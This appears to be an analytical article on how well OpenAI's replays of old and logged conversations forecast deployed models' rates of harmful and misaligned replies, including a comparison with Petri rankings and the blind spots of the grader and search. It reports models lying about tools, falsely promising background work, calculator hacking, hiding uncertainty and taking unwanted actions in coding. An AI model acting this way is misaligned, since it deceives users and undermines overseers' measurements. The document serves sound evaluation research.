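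Sheahan and Carroll's blog post on the same experiment gives less favourable averages than the paper, mainly because it includes two more models, OpenAI o3 and GPT-5. In the post, errors with WildChat are 1.86 times as large as with recent logs, compared with 1.4 times when calculated from the paper's figures. The average error for the misalignment categories is 3.6 in the post and 2.5 in the paper. OpenAI's announcement gives an error of 1.5 for recent logs, which is a median, whereas the 1.75 is an average.

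Some forecasts were much worse than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In six categories that they link to agentic work, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 for misalignment, since six of the eight misalignment categories are agentic. The averages may be geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very large errors, and the 37-fold comparison may use raw errors. The conclusion that WildChat predicts agentic faults poorly is therefore more reliable than the exact ratio.

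WildChat was a better predictor of calculator hacking, a fault its original users could not have encountered. GPT-5.1 did this at about the same rate on WildChat's conversations as in real use. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new model's behaviour when that behaviour depends on something people have always asked for, such as arithmetic.

Outside testers also usually lack access to a model's written reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. The increase in the paper was not statistically significant. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

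### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check each reply for anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations about serious dangers such as deception and resistance to oversight.

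Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order and had a rank correlation of 0.97. This is surprising, because many WildChat conversations are very short and few involve the dangers that Petri was built to explore.

One explanation is that models that behave well in everyday conversations also behave well when the stakes are high. If so, testers could learn something from a benign set about dangers it does not contain. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation: Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about refusals. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about serious dangers. They do not know which explanation is right.

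A third possibility is that both rankings mostly reflect the models' age. Scores improved over time on both measures, and any two tests on which newer models usually do better will produce similar rankings. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a better test. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models on the Petri chart from their release dates.

The judge may also be biased towards OpenAI's models, since it shares their policies. When another OpenAI model, o3, did the judging, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on the choice of judge, but both judges could share the same bias. A judge from another developer would be a better test of that.

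### Later forecasts

OpenAI still publishes forecasts, but outsiders have rarely been able to see how accurate they were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the harassment policy, and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. In July, OpenAI said it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its software too much to compare the old and new rates.

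For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI therefore replayed the same kind of traffic with both the old and the new model and reported the difference, which cancels any error that affects both models equally. Its forecasts included 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies), about 40% fewer bad replies about mental health, and no calculator hacking. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so one or two of the predicted changes could easily be due to chance.

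The card also compares GPT-5.5's replayed and real conversations. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures measure only the error from the test environment, so they can't be compared directly with the median of 1.5 in the June announcement, which also includes the error from old prompts. In the best check on a later forecast, replays of coding sessions predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use by OpenAI's staff found increases of similar size.

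No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Outsiders can replay WildChat, but only a company can check the forecasts against its own logs. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to do so, partly because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT and may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of competitors' models.

### What the checks could have missed

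The same grader produced both the forecasts and the rates measured after release, so the two can match even if the grader is often wrong. Suppose a fault occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader flags those 5 along with 15 harmless ones. The forecast and the measured rate will then both be about 20 per 100,000. If the next model halves the true rate, the measured rate will fall only to 17.5, and the improvement will look small. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision.

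The check also used the same filtered traffic as the forecast, so it gives no information about the messages left out. A filter that wrongly blocked attached medical documents, for example, would not affect either rate.

Each replay tests a single reply. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That may well be true in general for faults visible in one reply. The finding is weaker evidence for faults that build up gradually, because the grader labelled only the last reply in each conversation and would not have counted them in either the replay or the real traffic.

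There is even less evidence that replays can reveal unknown faults. Calculator hacking was the only important new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in these deployments. An automated search of GPT-5.1's replays would have found it before release, but the researchers ran that search afterwards, and the fault was fairly common. They call the result "limited positive evidence" of the search's sensitivity.

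For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and a search of 700,000 real conversations found none. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But this calculation assumes that the search finds every fault that appears at least ten times, which the study did not test.

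An unrealistic environment can hide new faults as well as distort the measured rates of known ones. If calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.4, the replay would have shown it in only 1.7 per 100,000 replies, or three or four times in 200,000. The search could easily have missed it, although users would have encountered it about twenty times as often.
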